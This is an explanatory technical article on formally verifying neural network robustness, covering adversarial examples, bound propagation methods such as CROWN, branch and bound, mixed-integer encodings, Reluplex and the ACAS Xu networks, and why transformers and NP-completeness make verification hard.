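# Formal verification of neural network robustness and the value of explanations without guarantees

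## What would it mean to prove a neural network robust, and what does an explanation offer instead?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. A proof covers every input in a stated set, however large, whereas a test tries one input at a time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Nobody can prove that a neural network always recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define mathematically what recognising a cat means. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to the input do not change the answer.

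Unlike a robustness proof, an explanation method tries to show someone, such as a doctor or a loan officer, why a network produced a particular output. Most of these methods do not prove that the reasons they give are correct. People offer both proofs and explanations as grounds for trusting a network, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Networks and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. It works in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the networks that verifiers handle, that function is most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input and computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an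 input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives 0. For whole layers, Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the same operation with a matrix of weights W and a vector of constants b:

z_next = ReLU(W z + b)

The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and several colleagues found that they could change a neural network's answer almost at will. They searched for the alteration to an image that most increased the network's error, and on some collections of photographs the altered images looked identical to the originals. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that changing a photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record could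 make a leading image classifier of the time give a different answer.

Their explanation of why this works uses only the weighted sum. Suppose an attacker may move each of n inputs by at most ε, and the weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes add up and the sum grows by ε·m·n. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With ε at 8/255, the sum moves by about 96 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size they typically move the sum by less than 2 times m. Ordinary noise therefore rarely exposes the problem, and training on noise does little to fix it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits with random noise added, and those networks still got between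 86% and 90% of adversarial images wrong, much like a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate on the same kind of attack to 17.9%.

The weakness remains after a decade of work on it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none reliably once an attacker could alter them. Commercial models that read both images and text have the same weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) misled GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with subtly altered pictures in up to 97% of attempts.

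### Local robustness

To prove that no adversarial example exists, one has to say exactly which altered inputs count. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, use the usual definition. A network f is locally robust at an input x, within radius ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. The condition therefore requires the network to give the same answer even if every number changes at once, each by up to ε. The inputs it covers are called the perturbation set.

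Researchers most often quote a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets every value rise or fall by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A person usually wouldn't notice the change. But each value at least eight steps from either end of the scale has 17 possible settings, so an image with 3,072 such values has 17 to the power 3,072 variants, a number about 3,780 digits long. That is too many to test, and the formal definition also includes all the fractional values in between.

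"Local" means that the property concerns one input and its surroundings, so a proof for one photograph of a dog implies nothing about the next. Under Le and Cao's definition, a locally robust network can still be wrong, because one that answered "cat" to everything would be locally robust everywhere. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) avoids this by requiring the answer to match the true label across the whole set. The field's main measure, certified accuracy, also requires correct answers, since it is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which someone has proved local robustness.

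We can state this condition equivalently in terms of margins. The margin against another class is the true class's score minus that class's score. The network gives the right answer throughout the perturbation set exactly when its margin against every other class stays above zero there. Proving robustness therefore means proving that the lowest value any of these margins reaches in the set is above zero.

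### Testing, attacking and proving

An attack searches for that low point. If it finds a margin below zero, the network is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running it on the altered input. If it finds none, the low point may still lie somewhere the search did not look. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a major machine-learning conference had just accepted and broke seven of them. Many defences of that period had seemed strong because they disrupted the slope information that standard attacks follow, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them.

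A proof, by contrast, establishes a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is above zero, no attack within the set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. According to Li and colleagues, testing a network against known attacks overestimates its robustness, while a proof underestimates it.

Attacks and proofs sometimes give nearly the same estimate of a network's robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with later verification in mind. It classified 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, a strong set of attacks failed on 36.69%, and a verifier proved robustness on 35.84% at radius 8/255. Its true robustness therefore lies between the last two figures, which are less than one percentage point apart. The paper also describes a network trained only on adversarial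 examples, which resisted the attacks on about 42% of images. But a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness on any of the first ten, so nobody can tell whether this network is more robust than the first.

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a stated property or to find a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides one way or the other. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. In the worst case, the time a complete verifier needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and with a time limit it will often answer "unknown" too, which is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

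The field's annual competition builds these priorities into its scoring, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16.

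Even a sound verifier proves robustness only for a mathematical model of the network, which is usually, but not always, close enough to the network that runs on a computer. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round, and rounding can change the sign of a margin very close to zero. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark, designed to provoke such errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 for related reasons, but they concede that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

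### How strong is the claim?

A proof over every input in a set is the strongest possible claim about a network's behaviour on that set. Statistical bounds are weaker because they hold only with a stated confidence. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses both. For one network, the paper counts an image as certified only when a computed lower bound on every margin is positive. For another, it adds random noise to the image 10,000 times, counts the answers, and derives a distance within which the majority answer should hold, with a 0.001 probability that the sample gave a misleading result. That risk is small for one image, but over 10,000 images it would allow up to about ten false certificates on average. The statistical bound also applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, which is a different classifier from the original network.

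Other statistical claims limit how often a network fails but leave open whether it ever does. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes running tests until they suffice to prove a claim of this kind. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs from a set produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that less than about one input in a thousand from that set fails. This may be the right assurance for a sensor that suffers random noise. It is weak against an attacker, because adversarial examples can be far rarer than one in a thousand and an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

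All other evidence, including accuracy on a test set or under attack, carries no guarantee, but it may still be good. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps 75.28% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks at radius 8/255, about twice the figure for the network of Melis and colleagues. That result has value, although the figure can only fall as attacks improve. Most explanations of a network's behaviour also come without a guarantee.

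### What an explanation is for

A verifier checks whether a network can go wrong on any input in a given set, while an explanation describes why the network produced a particular output. The most common kind is the post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training for a network that wasn't designed to be readable. It may be a map of the pixels that mattered most, or a ranking of the entries on a loan application. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules.

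Suppose a network that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner, because that hospital treats sicker patients. A verifier might well prove the network locally robust on every image in the archive, since a change of 8/255 per pixel does not erase a bold mark. The proof would be correct, but the network would be unfit for use elsewhere. A pixel map that highlighted the corner could show a radiologist the fault in seconds, even though nobody had thought to include it in a specification. However, the map could also hide the fault by highlighting the lungs when the output depended on the mark.

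A single run of the network shows whether a counterexample is real, but it can't show whether a pixel map is right, partly because people mean several different things when they say that a pixel "mattered". Some researchers also use verifiers to check explanations, as in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), but most of the explanations that people see come with no such check.

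### What is in dispute

It is unclear how large a network can be and still be verified. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the networks in the verification competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models can have hundreds of billions. They do not think the computation required should deter people, since each version of a network needs to be proved robust only once. But that argument applies only when a verifier can finish the proof.

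For networks beyond that range, explanations are often the only option left, and people disagree about whether unproved explanations are worth having. Defenders can point to cases like the mark on the X-ray, where an explanation exposes a fault that no specification mentioned. Critics worry that people given a plausible but false explanation will be more confident than if they had none.

Dolcetti and colleagues want regulators to require guarantees before a machine-learning system goes on sale. On present figures, that would mean a large loss of accuracy. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and the most attack-resistant one 93.6%, against 53.69% for the network that Melis and colleagues trained for proof. Their network is small, so the comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost to provability itself, but a buyer who insisted on proof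 at this radius would have to accept accuracy close to theirs. That would be absurd for sorting holiday photographs. For a system that steers a vehicle, the buyer might reasonably refuse both the unproved classifier and the inaccurate one. Both judgements fit the principle of proportionality, that the assurance demanded should rise with the risk of the use. The principle does not settle what to do about a high-risk use for which no adequate network comes with a proof.

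## How does a verifier prove anything about a nonlinear network?

To prove a network robust, a verifier has to show that every margin stays above zero throughout the perturbation set. This would be easy if the network only multiplied and added. Each margin would then be a weighted sum of the inputs, and the signs of the weights would show which corner of a box of inputs gives its lowest value. ReLUs make the proof harder because each one follows one straight line when its input is negative and another when it is positive. A network with 300 ReLUs can therefore combine these straight pieces in up to 2^300 ways, or about 2 × 10^90.

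Albarghouthi divides verification methods into two families. Abstraction-based methods push a whole set of inputs through the network at once and overestimate the set of possible outputs, so they never prove a false property, though they may fail to prove a true one. Constraint-based methods encode the network as an exact system of constraints and pass it to a solver. The two families have since converged, and a very small example shows how both work.

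### A network that can be checked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

f = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

We want to prove that f stays below 2.5, which would prove robustness if some margin were equal to 2.5 − f. The claim is true because raising x₁ raises both z₁ and z₂, so f is highest when x₁ = 1, where it equals (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2 whatever x₂ is. Nobody can spot such a shortcut in a network with thousands of units, so a verifier needs a mechanical procedure.

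### Interval bounds

The procedure that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. Here z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. Since the upper bound of 4 is more than 2.5, this neither proves nor disproves the claim, because f may never reach 4 on any allowed input.

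No input makes z₁ and z₂ both equal 2, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Replacing z₁ and z₂ with two separate ranges loses the information that both depend on the same x₂.

For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, suppose the incoming values have midpoints c and half-widths r. The outgoing sums then have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range completes the step. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that intervals are exact for the sums in the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. The error enters after that, and each later layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

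### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

A better bound keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose we know that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU simply returns z, and if u is at most 0 it returns 0. Verifiers call such a unit stable, and it causes no trouble. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is unstable, and three straight lines enclose the ReLU over that range:

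ReLU(z) ≥ 0

ReLU(z) ≥ z

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lines form a triangle, so this is known as the triangle relaxation. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, and the upper line becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1. Using it for both units gives

f ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound drops from 4 to 3, but that still isn't enough.

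Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a general method called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. To find an upper bound, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs, then replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each one that has a negative weight with a lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, plus a constant. CROWN repeats the step until it reaches a sum a·x + c over the inputs x. If each input coordinate can differ from the original x₀ by at most ε, the highest value of that sum is a·x₀ + c plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

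CROWN needs a unit's bounds l and u before it can draw the lines for that unit, so it has to run the same backward calculation for every hidden layer in turn. With m layers of n units each, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³, which is far slower than exponential growth. In 2018, the method handled a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

The tightness of the bounds l and u matters a great deal. The triangle's area is half of |l| times u, so doubling both bounds quadruples the room for error.

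### Splitting into cases

When one set of lines is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, z₁ ≤ 0 and z₁ ≥ 0. The first ReLU is exactly linear in each case.

If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns 0 and f is just ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2. That case is proved. If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns z₁, but the second still needs its upper line, and f ≤ z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. So this case needs another split, on the sign of z₂. Three cases then cover every input:

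| Case | What f becomes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | ReLU(z₂) | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 |

All three bounds are below 2.5, so the claim holds for every input in the square.

This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound for the whole problem, splits the problem if the bound is too weak, and repeats this on each part until it has proved every part or found an input that disproves the claim. It is complete for ReLU networks if the bounds account for the splits, because the network is linear on each part once every unstable unit has been split. With k unstable units, the worst case is 2^k cases. The two unstable units in the example could have required four cases, but a good bound closed one branch early, so three were enough. On real networks, nearly all the saving comes from closing branches early.

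The order of the splits matters too. A common rule is to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound and choose the best. A more careful version is to shortlist a few candidates and compute the bounds each would give.

### Tuning the slopes and using the splits

CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU can be any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. The example never used one, because both ReLUs had positive weights. Suppose instead that the output were g = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), whose true maximum is also 2. An upper bound on g needs a lower line for the second ReLU:

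g ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 − αz₂ = (0.5 − α)x₁ + (0.5 + α)x₂ + 1

With α = 1 the bound is 3. With α = 0.5 the x₁ term disappears and the bound is 2, which is exact.

Zhang and colleagues chose the slope by a fixed rule, taking 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, which keeps the line as close to the ReLU as possible on average. This raised the radius that CROWN could prove by up to 26% over an earlier method that gave the upper and lower lines the same slope. But the line can still be far from the ReLU at the input that matters. For g, the rule picks a slope of 1 and gives a bound of 3. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so stopping early can make the bound looser but never false.

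After splitting, bound propagation still takes its maximum over the whole box of inputs, including any part that the current case rules out. For example, suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Over the full square the bound is 3, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 1, which the case excludes. Older verifiers handled this problem by calling a linear programming solver, a general tool for finding the best value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Such solvers are slow and hard to run in parallel.

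*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the solver. In this case x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂), for any β of zero or more, never makes the expression smaller. With β = 1 the expression becomes x₁, so the bound falls from 3 to 1. The method gives each split unit its own β and tunes the βs together with the slopes. If no input satisfies all the splits, the right βs push the bound past any threshold and the verifier can close the case. On standard CIFAR-10 benchmarks, branch and bound with these bounds was up to a thousand times faster than with linear programming.

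### Bounding several units together

Before any split, tuning slopes and adding βs can't help prove the original claim about f. Take the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where z₁ and z₂ are both 1. Each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5 there, so together they allow f to be 3. No method that treats the two ReLUs separately can do better with these ranges. Shmuel and Katz (2026) describe this limit, known as the convex relaxation barrier, in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. They also describe one way around it, which is to use inequalities that involve several units at once.

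For the example one such inequality is

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The right-hand side equals x₁ + 1. Because f is convex, we only need to check the inequality at the four corners of the input square, where the two sides are equal. The inequality proves f ≤ 2 without any splitting. It works because z₁ and z₂ can't both be large. As x₁ and x₂ range over their square, (z₁, z₂) covers a diamond with half the area of the box given by the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂. The point (2, 2), where f would be 4, is in the box but outside the diamond.

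Inequalities like this are called cutting planes because they cut away impossible combinations and leave every real one. Useful ones are hard to find because a network has far more groups of units than units. Shmuel and Katz generate them for only a small number of units, chosen by the same rules that pick which unit to split. In their tests on digit classifiers, the established verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems with this addition and ran 17% faster. The α,β-CROWN verifier, which won the 2026 competition, also uses cutting planes, according to Ladner and colleagues.

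Zonotopes keep track of shared dependence in another way. A zonotope writes every value as a midpoint plus multiples of shared terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which may be anything from −1 to 1. In the example x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂, exactly. Each unstable ReLU lies in a band between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, which the zonotope expresses as 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, with a new e to stand for the error. Adding the two outputs gives

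f = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches CROWN's. The lower bound is worse than the 0 that plain intervals gave, because both edges of the band have to be parallel.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the same two-ReLU network as their running example, with inputs from 0 to 1. For these inputs, z₁ cannot be negative, so only z₂ needs a new error term. They track two inputs through one network using shared terms, which lets them bound the difference between the outputs more closely than two separate calculations could.

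The shape of the perturbation set also affects how closely a box fits it. If an attacker may change each number by up to ε, the set is itself a box. If the limit applies to the total distance moved, the set is a ball, and for a CIFAR-10 image the corners of the smallest box around that ball are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps more of the set's true shape as it passes through each layer. On five networks trained on digits and small photographs, the method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods for this kind of attack.

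### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly and many at a time, so a modern verifier can bound large batches of cases at once. Recalculating every bound after each split would still take too long. Tighter bounds on hidden units would help in every case, but there are so many units that most verifiers compute these bounds once, at the start, and then improve only the bound on the final output. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full recalculation can take 10 seconds for each case, compared with 0.3 seconds for updating the old formulas to a smaller box of inputs.

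Their method finds that smaller box by using information the verifier already has, and on the worked example it is enough to avoid splitting altogether. The straight-line bound gave f ≤ x₁ + 2. Any counterexample would need f to be at least 2.5, so it would need x₁ to be at least 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard all inputs with smaller x₁. On what remains, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The upper line becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and

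f ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

That is below 2.5, so the proof is complete. The gain is smaller on large networks, but Zhou and colleagues still cut the number of cases by up to 96% in some tests.

A verifier can also split the range of an input, for instance into x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0. This works well when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs in a CIFAR-10 image gives 2³⁰⁷², so for images verifiers split on ReLUs instead.

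### Writing the network as an exact set of constraints

All the methods so far start from an approximation and refine it. The other family starts with an exact description. Mixed-integer programming is a long-established technique for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and industry uses it for tasks such as scheduling. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU with input z and output y by adding one variable a that must be 0 or 1:

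y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. So a indicates which side of zero the unit is on, and the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. A stable unit needs no such variable. The worked example needs two, and their four settings give maxima of 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the solver returns the true answer, 2.

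A solver also runs branch and bound, using its own general-purpose methods, so it doesn't usually have to try every setting. It first lets a be any number between 0 and 1, which reduces the four constraints to the triangle relaxation and gives 3 for the example. It then fixes one variable at a time.

Tight bounds l and u matter here too. Some encodings replace both with a single number M, the larger of |l| and u. The encoding is still exact when a is 0 or 1, but the starting relaxation is looser, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) observes. For a unit whose input z lies between −0.5 and 2, the relaxation with l and u allows an output of up to 0.4 when z = 0, while the one with M allows up to 1.

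Tjeng and colleagues measured how tighter bounds affect verification time on a digit classifier trained to be robust, with ε = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and for most images the solver did not need to search at all. When they computed the bounds as if the image could change without limit, the average rose to 58 seconds and the solver had to explore hundreds of cases. Current verifiers also rely on tight bounds. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes them by propagation and then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Researchers are still looking for ways to use fewer whole-number variables, as in *SART* (2026).

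*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents another exact method. Its verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Simplex can't represent a ReLU, so Reluplex treats each unit's input z and output y as separate variables and temporarily allows y to differ from ReLU(z).

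In the example, it would look for values with f of at least 2.5. It might start with outputs of 2 and 0.5. An output of 2 from the first unit requires z₁ = 2, which forces x₁ = x₂ = 1. But then z₂ = 0, so the second output must change from 0.5 to 0, which lowers f to 2. The program keeps repairing such mismatches. It splits on a unit only after repairing the same pair five times, because most ReLUs are expected never to need a split. Here it would have to split, and each case would end in a contradiction.

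Whenever Reluplex tightens a variable's range, a unit may become stable and need no split. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the rest became stable. When a contradiction appears, the program also identifies which earlier split caused it, and can undo several splits at once. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition.

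### The aircraft networks

Reluplex became well known because Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a real collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes seven inputs, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and advises the aircraft to continue or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

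There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they had no proof for situations they had not simulated.

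Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One required that a network never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions, and they proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 networks, using about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, but ran out of time on the other four. They found a counterexample to one property, an input on which a network disagreed with the table. This confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the developers decided the behaviour was acceptable, so the property was wrong.

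Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 but about four hours at 0.1, because a larger perturbation set leaves more units unstable. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results carry the usual small risk of rounding errors, which they monitored but could not rule out.

By current standards these are tiny networks. At the time they were about ten times the size of anything that researchers had verified before.

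### Why attention is harder than ReLU

A ReLU takes one number as input, and splitting its input range at zero makes it exactly linear on each side. Some other common functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, also take one input, but they are curved, so no split makes them exactly linear. CROWN bounds them between well-chosen tangents and chords, which took only about 20% more time than handling ReLUs in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Operations that combine several uncertain numbers are harder to handle.

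Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many image models, contain many such operations. Their central component, attention, determines how much each part of the input, such as a word, should draw on every other part. For each pair of parts, the network multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into attention weights and multiplies those by a third list. Both factors in these multiplications depend on the input, whereas in an ordinary layer one factor is always a fixed weight, which makes the result a linear function of the input.

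Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, start from the standard bounds on a product. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

The lower bound holds because (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and the upper bound follows similarly. When x and y both range from −1 to 1, the bounds at x = y = 0 are −1 and 1, although the product is 0. The average gap between the product and either bound over this range is 1. For a ReLU over the same range, the average gap between the function and its upper line is 0.25.

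Splitting also helps less with the product than with a ReLU. One split removes a ReLU's gap entirely, but splitting the range of x at zero only halves the product's gap. Branch and bound still works, since smaller ranges give closer bounds, and α,β-CROWN applies it to general nonlinear functions. But unlike with ReLUs, no finite number of splits makes the description exact.

Softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Every weight therefore depends on every score. If there are two scores, each between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately and then divides gets an upper limit of about 3.7, even though a weight can never exceed 1. Verifiers use more careful formulas, but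 those also have to limit how much of the link between numerator and denominator they lose.

Many planes bound a product equally well on average, but the best one depends on the property to be proved. Huang and colleagues therefore blend them with adjustable parameters, which they tune for each problem as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. They proved 85% of the robustness problems that earlier methods had left undecided. The number of products is still a problem, because each one adds its own gap. With 100 words and lists of 64 numbers, a single attention unit multiplies 640,000 pairs of uncertain numbers to compute its scores and as many again to apply the weights.

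## How large a network can be verified today?

Branch and bound may have to examine 2^k cases when a network has k unstable ReLUs. Tighter bounds have greatly reduced the number of cases examined in practice. However, Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a stated property is NP-complete, which suggests that no verifier will avoid exponential growth on every network.

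NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence we can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. In verification the evidence is a counterexample, which we can check by running the network on it. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other question in NP translates into it. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for all of them, and in more than fifty years nobody has found one.

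### Turning logic into ReLUs

Researchers show that a problem is this hard by translating a problem already known to be hard into it. Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that are each either true (1) or false (0). The variables appear in a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to determine whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

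Take a network with one input per variable, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and give every clause its own ReLU. The ReLU for the clause above computes

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

The clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and there the ReLU returns 1. For all other combinations of zeros and ones it returns 0. Let one output of the network be

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of all the clause ReLUs).

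For inputs of zeros and ones, y₁ equals 1 if every clause is true and is at most 0 otherwise.

Fractions spoil this scheme. If every input is 0.5, all the clause ReLUs return 0, even when the clauses contradict one another. Another output can rule fractions out, at a cost of two more ReLUs per variable:

y₂ = the sum, over all variables x, of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that quickly decided every question about every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

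For a 3-SAT puzzle with v variables and c clauses, this network has one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 verification competition included 100 networks of this size and shape, because 3-SAT puzzles with known answers are good for catching faulty verifiers. The largest puzzles had 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations of values. Four tools solved all 100 problems, and α,β-CROWN usually needed less than a second.

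So a problem can belong to an NP-complete family and still be easy. The theorem implies that no complete verifier is fast on every network, unless all of NP turns out to be easy. It does not show how often training produces a hard network, and it does not limit incomplete methods such as CROWN, which always finish quickly because they may answer "unknown".

A counterexample to robustness is short, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. Most theorists expect that some 3-SAT puzzles without a solution have no short proof that no solution exists. If they are right, the theorem implies that some robust networks have no short proof of robustness, however good the verifier.

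### Three kinds of size

People usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters. This number largely determines how much memory and time a verifier needs to compute one set of bounds, but it is a poor guide to how many sets the verifier will need. One group in the competition consists of networks built as two-level lattices, with up to 67 million parameters each but only two inputs. Most of the weights are zero. Each of the group's 32 problems covered the network's whole input square. Five tools solved all of them, and α,β-CROWN took less than eight seconds on the largest networks.

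The number of unstable units matters more for the number of cases. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is stable and simply returns z. But we could replace it with a formula that gives the same value:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

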